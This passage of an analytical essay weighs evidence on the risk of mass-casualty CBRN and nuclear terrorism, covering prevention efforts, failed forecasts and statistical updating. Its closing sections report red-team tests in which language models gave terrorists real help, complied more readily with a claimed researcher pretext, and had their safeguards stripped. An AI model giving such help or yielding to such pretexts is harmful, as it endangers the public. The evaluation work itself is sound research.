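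Governments also removed bomb material from many countries. Allison reports that 52 states held weapons-usable material in 1991, 38 in 2009 and 24 in 2016, after four summits that President Obama had started. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, now counts 22. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study ordered by Congress, found that 32 countries and Taiwan had given up all their highly enriched uranium by 2018. The NNSA (2026), the US agency in charge of this work, reported in May 2026 that it had removed or otherwise disposed of more than 7,350 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium since 1996. That is enough for nearly 300 bombs at 25 kilograms each, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) figure for uranium that the National Academies use. The IAEA also counts 111 research reactors and medical isotope plants that have shut down or switched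 to safer fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela*.

These totals are only a rough guide to how much the danger has fallen. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that about 1,810 tons remained worldwide at the start of 2025, so the American effort dealt with roughly 0.4% of the material. But much of the rest is in military stockpiles, and Allison points out that civilian reactors are often less strictly guarded. Some of the removed material was also of little use to a bomb-maker. IPFM's *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026) explains that the latest shipment, 13.5 kilograms from Venezuela, was uranium in spent fuel from a reactor that closed in 1991. It was enriched to just above 20%, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%.

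Ukraine is the best example of why removing nuclear material was useful. In 2010 it had enough for 15 bombs, at sites that included Sevastopol and Kharkov. American inducements and pressure persuaded President Viktor Yanukovych to give the material up, and in 2012 he announced that it was gone. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea, where Sevastopol lies, and armed groups took over government buildings in eastern Ukraine. The removal kept the material out of these groups' reach, though nobody can show that any of them would have built or sold a bomb.

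Allison also credits the war on al-Qaeda. Until late 2001 the group had a headquarters, training camps and a government that tolerated it. After the American invasion of Afghanistan, it lost the camps and most of its leaders, and the survivors spent much of their time in hiding. At home, the United States doubled its intelligence budget, tripled the FBI's and installed 1,300 radiation detectors at ports.

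### Allison's two defences

Allison himself credits prevention less than this list suggests. He had bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would happen before the end of 2014. After losing, he argued that the result showed very little. A coin with a 51% chance of heads lands tails 49% of the time, and lands tails twice in a row about a quarter of the time. He wrote that refuting him statistically would take "a lifetime of successive decades" without an attack.

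Allison is right that one decade without an attack can't refute a forecast of roughly even odds. But his 2004 forecast assumed that governments would do little more than they were already doing, and his article describes thousands of things they did. If those actions mattered, the forecast's assumption didn't hold, so the lack of an attack doesn't count against it. If they didn't matter, then by his odds the world was lucky. Allison offers both defences without choosing between them.

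His next forecast is easier to judge because it already allowed for prevention. After weighing everything that had raised or lowered the risk, he put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world by the end of 2024 at 51% or higher. There was no attack, so his Brier score is at least 0.26, and he can't use prevention as an excuse.

He thought that other developments had cancelled the gains from prevention. North Korea had built a nuclear arsenal and might sell weapons from it, and Pakistan was developing small battlefield weapons that terrorists could steal more easily. Cooperation with Russia on nuclear security had collapsed in 2014. American strikes in at least seven Muslim-majority countries had given more people a motive for revenge. He therefore answered the question in his title by saying that the world had mostly beaten the odds. If both of his estimates are right,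 the world avoided an attack through luck that had a probability of about 24%, so anyone who credits prevention instead has to reject his second estimate.

Allison also asked why nobody had carried out another attack on the scale of September 11, with any weapon. He found no shortage of motives, means or targets. Terrorists had mostly lacked organisational skill, which he called their "Achilles' heel". This explanation is closer to the skeptics' case than to the claim that locks and detectors prevented an attack.

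### Why silence cannot settle the question

The *prevention paradox* is that successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. The National Academies committee worried that, without a major shock to confirm the threat, the nation's attention had "started to drift". Governments may then cut the programmes that kept them safe. The worry is reasonable, but forecasters can use the same argument to defend any failed forecast, by claiming that their warning led others to prevent the attack.

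More years without an attack can't establish whether prevention worked, because they are evidence only about the hazard that remains after prevention. If h is the annual hazard had governments done nothing, and e is the share of attacks that prevention stops, the remaining hazard is h × (1 − e). If h is 6.9%, the lowest figure that fits Allison's 2004 forecast, and prevention stops 95% of attacks, the remaining hazard is about 0.35% a year. A skeptic who thinks that h was only 0.35% and that prevention did nothing gets the same number. Both views imply a 93% chance of twenty years without an attack, and they also imply the same chance for any longer period.

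A defender of the warnings can also keep raising e, say from 95% to 99%, as years pass without an attack. Estimates of e therefore need evidence other than the absence of an attack. If prevention is the main reason the predicted attack didn't happen, the authorities should have caught some plotters who were close to success, and attackers should have done better wherever protection was weak or the weapon was hard to guard.

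### How many advanced plots were stopped?

Allison writes that dozens of planned terrorist attacks have failed or been foiled. His two examples, the 2009 Christmas Day "underwear bomber" and the 2010 Times Square car bomber, both used conventional explosives.

Many plots involving poisons and germs were interrupted. Of the 593 events in Binder's count, 309 never reached an attempted attack, in some cases because of the police. But there appears to be no known case in which the authorities stopped plotters who had both an agent and a means of delivery able to kill 1,000 people. Al-Qaeda's biologists in Afghanistan had no dangerous strain, and the Iraqi network that American investigators broke up in 2004 had not managed to make a nerve agent. In what may be the closest thing to a recent nuclear plot, Belgian police discovered that Islamic State members involved in the 2015 attacks had surveillance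 footage of a nuclear research site. The footage suggests interest in the site, but it isn't evidence that they were close to having a bomb.

Bunn's model, described earlier, shows how surprising the lack of advanced nuclear plots is. He assumed 0.6 attempts a year, each with a 20% chance of obtaining a weapon or the material for one. That implies 2.4 expected successes from 2006 to 2026, but none is publicly known. The table compares this figure with those implied by Bunn's estimate of what better security could achieve and by a skeptic's assumption that each attempt has a 1% chance, at the same attempt rate.

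| Assumption | Expected acquisitions in twenty years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Bunn's original figures | 2.4 | 9% |
| Bunn's figures with better security | 1.1 | 34% |
| Bunn's attempt rate, 1% chance per attempt | 0.12 | 89% |

If Bunn's starting figures were right, the record is nearly four times as likely with better security as without it, which supports prevention. But the record is more than twice as likely under the skeptic's assumption as under Bunn's figures with better security, and the skeptic's assumption leaves little for better security to prevent.

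The evidence is weaker than the ratios make it seem, because governments may have kept a case secret. The National Academies committee reviewed classified programmes and wrote a classified annex. Good security can also discourage a group from trying, which leaves no plot to uncover. Even so, anyone who defends the warnings by pointing to secret plots or plots that never began is again explaining the absence of an attack with things nobody can check.

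### Places and periods with weak prevention

Terrorists have sometimes had a great deal of freedom to work.

| Where and when | What was missing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1990–95 | Effective police attention to Aum Shinrikyo | About 20 deaths from sarin, none from germs |
| Former Soviet states, 1990s | Reliable guards and inventories for bomb material | Thefts, but no known sale to terrorists |
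| Afghanistan, about 1999–2001 | A government willing to stop al-Qaeda | No deaths |
| Mosul, 2014–17 | Any authority except Islamic State | Poor mustard gas, few deaths |
| United States, from August 2023 | Federal anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants | No attack on the Maryland list by the end of 2024 |

Aum is the most informative case. The cult had money, scientists and years with almost no interference from the authorities, yet its germ programme failed completely, so prevention cannot explain that failure. Its sarin attacks are a less clear test because the cult rushed the batch it used on the Tokyo subway, but its earlier attack in Matsumoto killed even fewer people.

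Islamic State's failure is almost as strong a piece of evidence. Peter Bergen, a terrorism analyst writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), notes that the group attracted 40,000 recruits from around the Muslim world and still could not create an effective WMD programme. But it was fighting a war at the time, and places without police are often too chaotic for careful laboratory work. Failures there may therefore understate what a skilled group could do in a stable country that ignored it. This objection doesn't apply to Aum, which worked in one of the most orderly countries in the world.

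The nuclear case from the 1990s is harder to judge. Bunn argued in *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11* (Issues in Science and Technology) that most nuclear facilities could not reliably repel a force like the 40 gunmen who seized a Moscow theatre in 2002. Thieves did get material out, as the 18 cases mentioned earlier show, and Aum and al-Qaeda were both looking for it, but as far as anyone knows the thieves never met either group. Police stings and luck both helped keep them apart. A skeptic can say that a decade of poor security passed without disaster, but Bunn could reply that one competent middleman would have been enough to connect the thieves with a buyer.

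Congress let American chemical security standards expire at the end of July 2023, and the National Academies' chemical committee asked it to restore them, according to Fuller (2024), in *New Reports Evaluate U.S. Readiness to Prevent, Counter, and Respond to Threats*. The lapse is too short to show much about whether the standards prevented attacks, because companies did not immediately remove protections such as fences and successful attacks on chemical plants were already rare before the standards expired.

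### What guards can and cannot protect

How much prevention can explain depends on the weapon. No terrorist group can make highly enriched uranium or plutonium, because that takes large industrial plants. The material for any terrorist nuclear bomb therefore has to come from a limited number of buildings, which governments can guard or empty. The National Academies committee calls getting enough uranium the hardest step in building a crude bomb, and thinks a determined group might manage the rest.

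For a nuclear bomb, the skeptics' and defenders' explanations overlap. Mueller says the task is too hard for terrorists, but much of what makes it hard is that governments lock up the uranium. It would be easier if they stopped, so a long record of failure under good security is weak evidence of what would happen without it.

Germs have no comparable bottleneck. In the same issue of PRISM as Allison, Ackerman and Jacome count more than 1,500 culture collections that could supply a pathogen, and many dangerous microbes also occur in nature. Chemicals are even more widespread. Fuller reports that Timothy Shepodd, a co-chair of the chemical committee, said nobody could spot every chemical threat, let alone stop them all.

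Chemical and biological weapons were hard to make and deliver effectively, and terrorists had simpler ways to kill. This explains the lack of catastrophes better than guards do. If guards were the main reason, the least guarded weapons should have caused the first catastrophes. Terrorists have used chemicals, the least guarded, far more often than any other type of WMD, so access affects how often they attack, but easy access has not led to mass killing. Controls may still have helped in the case of anthrax, since Aum and al-Qaeda both failed to obtain a virulent strain.

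Prevention is therefore a plausible explanation for why Allison's forecast of a nuclear attack did not come true, but a much weaker one for forecasts of biological attacks, including the biological part of the 2008 commission's forecast.

### The cost of acting on the warnings

Removing uranium from a disused reactor is cheap and harms almost nobody, but other responses were expensive and harmful. The most destructive was the invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration argued that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda, and both premises were false. Bergen puts the death toll of the invasion and the civil war that followed at some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. As Bergen observes, the war also created the alliance it was meant to prevent, because it helped to bring former Iraqi officials and jihadists together in al-Qaeda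 in Iraq. That group later put chlorine in truck bombs.

Even on the assumptions of those who warned, the war is hard to justify as prevention. If a nuclear attack would kill half a million people, Allison's figure for midtown Manhattan, the war would have had to lower the chance of one by about 41 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused. In Bunn's model, supply by all states combined adds only about one percentage point to the ten-year risk. It would add about 12 if state suppliers were ten times as likely to deliver as Bunn assumed. But fear of terrorists with such weapons was only one of the reasons for the war.

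The case for biodefence spending is less clear. If a major germ attack would cost $4 trillion, Bunn's figure for a nuclear one, the $57 billion that the United States authorized up to 2008 was well spent if it lowered the chance of one such attack by 1.4 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it did. Part of the spending may have raised the risk, because it paid for growth in germ research that Leitenberg thinks made another attack by an insider more likely.

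Allison thinks American counterterrorism operations were immensely successful at hunting down senior militants, but he warns that they could create more enemies than they killed. A fair estimate of what prevention achieved has to account for any attackers those operations motivated.

### The risk that remains

The National Academies committee spent 18 months on its nuclear study. Its dozen or so members included Jessica Stern, one of Koblentz's pragmatists. The committee did not foresee an imminent attack with a nuclear weapon and considered a dirty bomb more likely. It found that terrorists could carry out a nuclear attack only with a state's help, or if a state or its controls failed.

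The committee nevertheless worried that the situation was getting worse. About 85 facilities still ran on highly enriched uranium, 56 of them in Russia, which had left the programme for taking back fuel it had supplied to other countries. Since 2020 the world's stock of separated civilian plutonium had grown by more than 17,000 kilograms, enough for over 2,000 bombs if each needs eight kilograms, the figure the IAEA uses. The committee also thought that the number of groups with a motive to use nuclear or radioactive devices was probably growing, while American agencies were shifting their attention to Russia and China.

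The committee wrote in its preface that the risk of a terrorist nuclear attack on American soil "has not diminished". This is hard to reconcile with its praise for programmes that it says reduced the risk. Like Allison, it may have meant that new dangers had offset the gains, but it gave no probability for either date, so nobody can check the claim. Bunn, who produced the 29% model, became less worried about the odds. He wrote in *Twenty Years After 9/11, Terrorists Could Still Go Nuclear* (2021) that the probability "appears to be low", though the consequences still justified more prevention.

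Nuclear security is now getting worse in some of the countries where it matters most. NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports that the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points, the first decline since its index began. In May 2024 an international conference on nuclear security ended without a ministerial declaration for the first time. An opinion article in Global Security Review mentions this but says the risk has arguably not grown, even though American priorities have shifted. If protection keeps weakening for another decade and still no group obtains bomb material, it will be harder to argue that prevention kept an attack from happening.

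## How much three decades without a catastrophe should change an estimate

No attack with a CBRN agent has killed 1,000 people in the roughly 31 years since Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Whatever the reason, that record is evidence, and the hazard formula introduced earlier shows which estimates it counts against and how strongly.

### What a zero can rule out

If the annual hazard of an attack is h, the chance of T years without one is exp(−hT). Setting that chance at 5% and solving for h gives 2.996 / T, which statisticians round to 3 / T and call the *rule of three*. Medical researchers use it to infer, for example, that if none of 1,500 trial patients has a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below 1 in 500. For 31 years without an attack, the rule gives an upper bound of 3 / 31, or 9.7% a year.

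This means that a hazard above 9.7% would have produced so long a quiet period less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that the hazard is below 9.7%.

The upper bound is too loose to rule out even the 6.9% a year implied by Allison's "more likely than not within a decade". Counting from 1945 would lower the bound to 3.7%, but Bunn thinks there may have been no group capable of a nuclear attack before the late 1980s. If so, the earlier years are poor evidence of the risk once such groups exist.

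| Annual hazard | Chance of 31 years without an attack | How many times likelier the quiet is at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 22 |
| 6.9% | 12% | 8.5 |
| 3.5% | 34% | 3.0 |
| 1% | 73% | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 1.03 |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 1 |

The last column gives *likelihood ratios*, which show how far the evidence should shift the odds between two hypotheses. Someone who in 1995 thought annual hazards of 1% and 0.01% equally plausible should now favour the lower one by only 58 to 42. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 300 years without an attack. The difference still matters because, at Bunn's cost of $4 trillion per attack, the expected loss is $40 billion a year at 1% and $400 million at 0.01%.

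### How much Allison's forecast loses

Allison's 2004 forecast implied at most a 50% chance of a decade without an attack, while someone who thought the risk was near zero would have put that chance at almost 100%. Ten years without an attack therefore reduce the odds of Allison's forecast, relative to the near-zero view, by a factor of two. If the lowest annual risk consistent with the forecast is extended to 2026, the chance of 22 years without an attack is 22%, and the factor grows to 4.6.

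That extension is contestable because Allison's forecast had a deadline and assumed that governments stayed "on the current path". Applying his 6.9% to 2020 judges the forecast on a year it didn't cover and under different conditions from the ones it assumed.

A critic can avoid the problem by using Allison's second forecast, which already allowed for prevention. Together, his two forecasts implied about a 24% chance of no catastrophe, so the absence of one counts against them by a factor of about four.

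A factor of four against Allison should lower an undecided reader's confidence that he was right, rather than the person who saw almost no risk, from 50% to 20%. A reader who started out 90% confident in Allison should still be 69% confident.

### The same quiet, two different answers

Most people would spread their belief over a range of hazards rather than hold just two hypotheses. The usual way to do this is with a gamma distribution, a curve with two parameters, *a* and *b*. It gives each hazard *h* a weight proportional to *h*^(*a*−1) × exp(−*bh*), and its average is *a*/*b*. Using it is roughly like having already seen *a* attacks in *b* years.

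If attacks arrive independently at a constant rate (a *Poisson process*), updating on T years without an attack multiplies the weight on each possible rate h by exp(−hT). The weights become h^(a−1) × exp(−(b + T)h), the same kind of curve with b + T in place of b. The average rate falls from a / b to a / (b + T). If n attacks had occurred in those years, the average would be (a + n) / (b + T).

Suppose two analysts in 1995 both expect 3% a year, one of them loosely and the other firmly.

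| Starting view | a | b | Average in 1995 | After 31 quiet years | Had there been one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.3 | 10 | 3% | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| Firm | 9 | 300 | 3% | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The two analysts began with the same estimate and saw the same events, but their estimates now differ almost fourfold. An estimate halves after b years without an attack, which means ten years for the loose analyst and 300 for the firm one. Such firmness is hard to justify here, because nobody has close to 300 years of relevant experience. But the loose analyst shouldn't be too confident in her 0.7% either, since a single attack would have left her estimate above 3%.

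Booker and colleagues warn that a firmly held starting view (a strong prior) can overpower sparse data. Their update of the Lugar survey, from 29.2% to 23.2%, in effect gives the panel's opinions as much weight as about four decades of observation. The date of the starting view also matters. Lugar's experts already knew in 2005 that the previous ten years had passed without a catastrophe, so updating their answers on all 31 years would count those ten years twice.

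Some statisticians try to avoid choosing a prior by adding a fixed number of imaginary observations to each possible outcome. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), a study for the US Defense Department by a group of scientific advisers, lists several such conventions in an appendix. Pierre-Simon Laplace added one observation per outcome. After 31 years without a catastrophe, that gives an annual probability of 1 / 33, or 3.0%. Harold Jeffreys added half an observation, which gives 0.5 / 32, or 1.6%. Laplace's estimate is nearly double Jeffreys's, though neither convention uses any information about terrorists.

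### One decade counted four times

Multiplying the missed forecasts together would overstate the case against the warnings. Allison, Perry and the 2008 commission each put the odds of an attack at about even or higher, and the Lugar panel averaged 29% for a nuclear attack within ten years. The chances they left for no attack multiply to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.71 × 0.5, or about 9%, which would seem to count against the warnings by a factor of 11.

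But the four forecasts are not separate tests, because a single nuclear attack on an American city in 2009 would have fulfilled all of them. They also came partly from the same people, since Allison made the first one, answered Lugar's survey and sat on the commission. If the forecasters shared one mistaken picture of what terrorists could do, the four failures are evidence of only that one mistake. For the same reason, their agreement beforehand should not have counted as four separate reasons to worry.

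### How close the failures came

The count of zero catastrophes leaves out failed attempts. The hazard is the number of serious attempts a year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, so the failures might seem to offer much more data.

Simply counting failed attempts adds almost nothing to an estimate of the annual hazard. Suppose there were ten serious attempts in 31 years, or 0.32 a year, and none caused a catastrophe. The 95% upper bound on the chance of success is then 26% per attempt, which implies a hazard of up to 8.4% a year. Now suppose historians discover ten more failures. Success looks less likely, with an upper bound of 14% per attempt, but attempts were also twice as frequent, so the hazard could be as high as 9.0% a year.

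JASON describes how industrial safety engineers picture accidents as a pyramid, with many small ones at the base and a rare disaster at the top, and try to prevent disasters by reducing the small accidents. An engineer would treat a botched poison attack as a warning, whereas Leitenberg treats it as a sign of the attackers' incompetence.

How close the attempts came to catastrophe is much better evidence than how many there were. Suppose one analyst thinks that a serious programme has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that half of failures come close. Another thinks the chance is 0.1% and that only one failure in twenty comes close. If six programmes then fail, that alone favours the second analyst by less than 2 to 1. If none of the six came close, the evidence favours the second analyst by 88 to 1. If one did, the ratio falls to less than 5 to 1, and if two did, the evidence favours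 the first analyst by about 4 to 1.

So the estimate depends heavily on how to classify one or two cases, mainly Aum's sarin attack in Tokyo and the anthrax letters. A reader who counts both as near misses can reasonably draw the opposite conclusion from the same thirty years as a reader who counts neither.

JASON proposed that researchers compile hoaxes, statements of intent and purchases of restricted materials, then check whether these correlated with failed attempts and small attacks. It noted that Aum's failed anthrax attack came two years before its sarin attack in Tokyo, so failure with one weapon need not mean that a group has given up. But it warned that groups may exaggerate or hide what they can do, which would distort the statistics.

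### What small attacks imply about large ones

Deaths from terrorism have a *heavy tail*. Most attacks kill few people, but very deadly ones are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, death tolls roughly followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the death toll makes attacks at least that deadly about 25 times rarer.

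The simplest version of their calculation starts with the 994 attacks in their data that killed ten or more people. They put the death toll of September 11 in New York at 2,749, about 275 times the ten-death threshold. Under the power law, each of the 994 attacks has a probability of 275^−1.4, or 0.00038, of being at least that deadly. The expected number of such attacks is then 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.38), or about 32%.

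Clauset and Woodard then tested how far this depended on their assumptions. They took September 11 out of the data, resampled the rest 10,000 times and fitted a new curve to each sample. They also tried two other curves that fall off faster for the largest attacks. Their estimates ran from 11% to 35%, which suggests September 11 was not a statistical outlier, even though it killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest attack in the data.

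Their breakdown by weapon is more relevant here. Over the forty years, they put the chance of an attack that deadly at 37% for explosives but only 2.3% for chemical and biological weapons, with a 90% interval from zero to 8.5%. Unconventional weapons had a heavier tail than guns or bombs, but chemical and biological attacks of any size were so rare that the heavier tail barely raised the estimate. A 2.3% chance over forty years is about 0.06% a year, far lower than 31 years without a catastrophe could establish by themselves. The rate would be higher for a threshold of 1,000 deaths, perhaps up to four times as high.

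The same reasoning can be tried on Binder's list, which has at least 65 attacks since 1990 in which a CBRN agent killed someone. If their death tolls follow a power law all the way down to one death, the exponent for terrorist attacks in general gives about a 0.01% chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The heavier tail that Clauset and Woodard found for international attacks gives 0.3%. Sixty-five cases are too few to show which exponent is right, but both results are well below the 3.5% implied by Bunn's model. They give the middle view some numerical support, at least for poisons and germs.

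Comparisons of past deaths, like Leitenberg's with influenza, can be very misleading when rare, very large attacks could account for most of the expected deaths. The attacks on Binder's list killed 546 people in 35 years, or about 16 a year. If there is also a 0.1% annual chance of a nuclear attack that kills half a million people, that adds 500 expected deaths a year, even though most centuries would pass without such an attack.

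The crux is whether small attacks are evidence about large ones. In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Clauset and Woodard (2014) find it puzzling that the worldwide pattern is so smooth when each attack depends so much on local accidents, but they think this smoothness may allow accurate estimates of large events. A study of nearly 400 groups, cited in a review of terrorism risk methods by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, also suggests that small attacks are evidence about large ones. Larger and more experienced groups attacked more often, but their attacks were no deadlier, so a very deadly attack was as likely to come from a small group as from a large one.

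Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception, because most of the data comes from attacks with bombs and guns, which don't show how often terrorists can obtain uranium. JASON points out that a smooth overall curve may combine different processes. One of them could be extremely deadly and too rare to have appeared yet, but still more common than the curve implies. JASON gives the example of a terrorist nuclear attack.

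Forecasts from such curves also span a very wide range. Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance that another attack as deadly as September 11, with any weapon, would occur between 2012 and 2021.

| Deadly attacks a year worldwide | Estimated chance of an attack as deadly as September 11 |
|---|---|
| 400 | 4–12% |
| 2,000 | 19–46% |
| 10,000 | 64–94% |

*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013) drew attention to the full range of estimates, from 4% to 94%. No single attack of that size occurred in the following decade, but the middle scenario had put the chance of a decade without one at 54% to 81%, so the outcome does little to refute the estimates. A 2014 response with the same title adds that people are tempted to treat a chance of 11–35% as near certainty and one in a million as near impossibility.

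### A hazard that moves

Nearly all of these calculations assume a constant hazard, but the hazard of terrorism changes over time. In Clauset and Woodard's data, deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

A long period without an attack does not always mean lower risk. The Combating Terrorism Center describes models in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of others, so a lull implies lower risk. But it also cites a study of Israel from 1949 to 2004, in which a long time without an attack signalled lower risk in most places and higher risk in important ones such as regional capitals.

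How much 31 years without a catastrophe should change an estimate depends heavily on whether the hazard has been rising or falling. If the hazard had been a constant 5% a year, the chance of no catastrophe in that time would have been only 21%. If it doubled every decade and has only now reached 5%, the chance was 53%. The record is therefore weak evidence against a danger that has grown recently, which is the kind that Danzig described and that estimates based on new AI systems concern. It is stronger evidence against a danger that used to be larger. If the hazard had halved every decade to reach 1% now, the chance would have been 34%, compared with 73% for a constant 1%.

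A cautious analyst might give old years less weight. If each year counts for 10% less than the one after it, the 31 years count as fewer than ten. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 31% a year, which rules out almost nobody's estimate, and the loose analyst's estimate becomes 1.5% instead of 0.7%. But the 10% is one more judgement about how fast the world changes, and there is no obvious way to choose it.

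### Can anyone validate such a model?

The Defense Department had asked JASON whether scientific models could accurately anticipate WMD terrorism. JASON found no credible method that could. It argued that nobody can check a predictive model against events that have never occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". Some people had told the group that the threat was too urgent for the usual scientific tests. JASON rejected this argument and compared the problem to finding a cure for cancer, where progress comes in small steps that others can verify.

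JASON did allow that researchers could test a model's predictions of how often small attacks happen, then extrapolate to large ones. Seismologists do something similar with earthquakes, but they also map faults and understand some of the physics, and JASON saw no equivalent for terrorists. If large attacks have different causes from small ones, researchers won't find out until a large attack happens.

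Downes and Hobbs are more pessimistic about estimating the risk of nuclear terrorism. They call it a *virtual risk*, John Adams's term for dangers with so little relevant data that no expert has the experience to calibrate an estimate. Their example is an invasion by hostile aliens. Cholera was once mysterious too, but doctors could count cases and trace them to a source.

As a symptom, they point to published estimates that differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. They get that figure by treating Allison's "more likely than not" and Mueller's one in three billion as annual probabilities, but Allison's covers ten years and Mueller's covers one attempt. The mistake hardly affects their argument, because the two estimates still differ by a factor of about 400 million when both are converted to annual probabilities using Bunn's 0.6 attempts a year.

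They are right about the low end of that range, because a count of zero will never distinguish an annual hazard of one in a million from one in a billion. But they go too far at the high end, where 31 years without a catastrophe are real evidence against a constant annual hazard of 10% or more. Refusing to give a number also doesn't remove the need for a judgement. The Combating Terrorism Center argues that a qualitative rating such as "low" is just a prior that the analyst hasn't written down. Writing it down at least lets someone else work out how much each year without a catastrophe should change it.

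Other analysts have changed what validation means. The chapter *Validating Terrorism Risk Assessment Models* examines how to validate models of WMD terrorism when there are no events to compare them with, using a definition of validation that its authors had already devised for that situation. Their goal is to give the most effective advice on managing the risk. That goal is sensible when choosing between better locks and better detectors, since one may be the better choice across a wide range of hazard levels. But a model could meet that goal and still be wrong about the hazard by a factor of a hundred, so meeting it would not justify quoting the model's probability as a forecast.

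One of JASON's rules for testing models is that test data work only once. If a modeller adjusts her model after seeing the result, the same data can't test the new version. Bunn published his figures in 2006, so the next twenty years were a fair test of them. His model gave those years a 50% chance of passing without a nuclear attack, so the outcome counts against it by at most two to one, even compared with a model that put the chance at 100%. Someone who builds a model in 2026 and arrives at 0.1% a year already knows about the three decades without a catastrophe, so she can't cite them as confirmation.

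## Whether AI removes the barriers that stopped earlier attempts

Thirty-one years without a catastrophe are a good guide to the next few only if the barriers that stopped earlier attempts still hold. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda never had a dangerous germ strain or people practiced in handling one. Aum also released its sarin badly. Most other terrorists never tried, because guns and bombs were easier. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could weaken some of these barriers and leave others unchanged.

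### Old hype and new alarm

Terrorism analyst Peter Bergen regards the warnings after September 11 as hype, but in September 2026 he wrote that, with AI and synthetic biology, terrorists "will likely be able to create pathogens" in a way that earlier militants could not. He trusts the AI warnings more because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. In June 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI warned that some AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures.

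That is a weak reason. Executives know what their unreleased models can do, but they have no special knowledge of terrorists, and warning that a product outperforms virologists also advertises the product. The two men were supporting mandatory screening of DNA orders, which would mostly burden the companies that make DNA. But their incentives are mixed, because alarm also invites regulation of AI companies. The old warnings didn't come only from politicians, either. Allison was a professor when he made his forecasts, and Rees is an astronomer.

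METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a model's score does not show that someone who reads its answers can do the work.

Bergen also points out that terrorists are often well educated. He and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university. But Aum had recruited from Japan's best science departments, and Binder found that many people who sought CBRN weapons and failed had studied at university. Education makes the future more dangerous only if AI supplies what those people lacked. Bergen's best scientific example is an August 2026 announcement by Stanford scientists that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, which could be used to kill bacteria. This does not show that AI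 can fill that gap, because the scientists already had expertise and a laboratory.

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security scholars at Coventry University, had argued the opposite case that May. They say terrorists rarely work at the frontiers of science and instead find new uses for cheap, reliable things, as the Provisional IRA did when it used Swiss parking timers in its bombs. They accept that AI speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but they see little evidence that terrorists could feasibly use a chatbot to develop a new kind of weapon, and they think chemical and biological weapons still take a great deal of skill. They also note that President Obama warned in 2009 of terrorist cyberattacks launched with "a few key strokes". Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

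In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), Adam Hadley accepts nearly all of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that works against terrorists' use of the internet. He is most worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. People have stripped the safeguards from large ones within days of release, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Hadley considers such a model close to an ideal terrorist technology by the skeptics' criteria, because it is cheap, simple and hard to detect.

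His reply is convincing for planning an ordinary attack, where advice may be much of what a terrorist needs. For a biological weapon, it shows only that the adviser is cheap and easy to reach. A group that prefers reliable methods would still want the weapon itself to be reliable.

### What chatbots add to a search engine

Early skeptics of AI-assisted bioterrorism argued that chatbots could tell people only what a search engine would already find, according to Transformer's February 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, but that argument has become less convincing over time.

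Hadley's organisation put questions about 26 kinds of terrorist misuse to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers, each a reply to a single question with no follow-up and no trick to get around the safeguards. The graders compared the answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond that. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. They fulfilled 17% of requests when the questioner stated a wish to do harm and 42% when the questioner claimed to be a researcher.

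The headline figure partly reflects the choice of models. Two of the 27 were versions with their safeguards deliberately removed, and they fulfilled 89% and 100% of requests. If every model got the same number of questions and nearly all of those two models' answers counted as real help, the other 25 gave real help on about 28% of requests. But the test was easy for the models to pass compared with real use, where a user who gets a refusal can ask again.

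The results are better evidence about terrorism in general than about CBRN weapons. Fifteen models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information on CBRN weapons or explosives. Nine gave accurate, usable instructions, but the only examples Hadley describes concern explosives, so the count does not show how many would have helped with a germ or a nerve agent. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that the models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those in a group that included improvised chemical weapons.

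### From good answers to laboratory work

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people instead of models. Ten novices from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer tasks on a computer. Novices with AI outperformed both novices who had only the internet and experts. The question-answering part included only ten novices, but its results agree with the scores models get on their own, so someone with no training in biology can now get expert-level answers.

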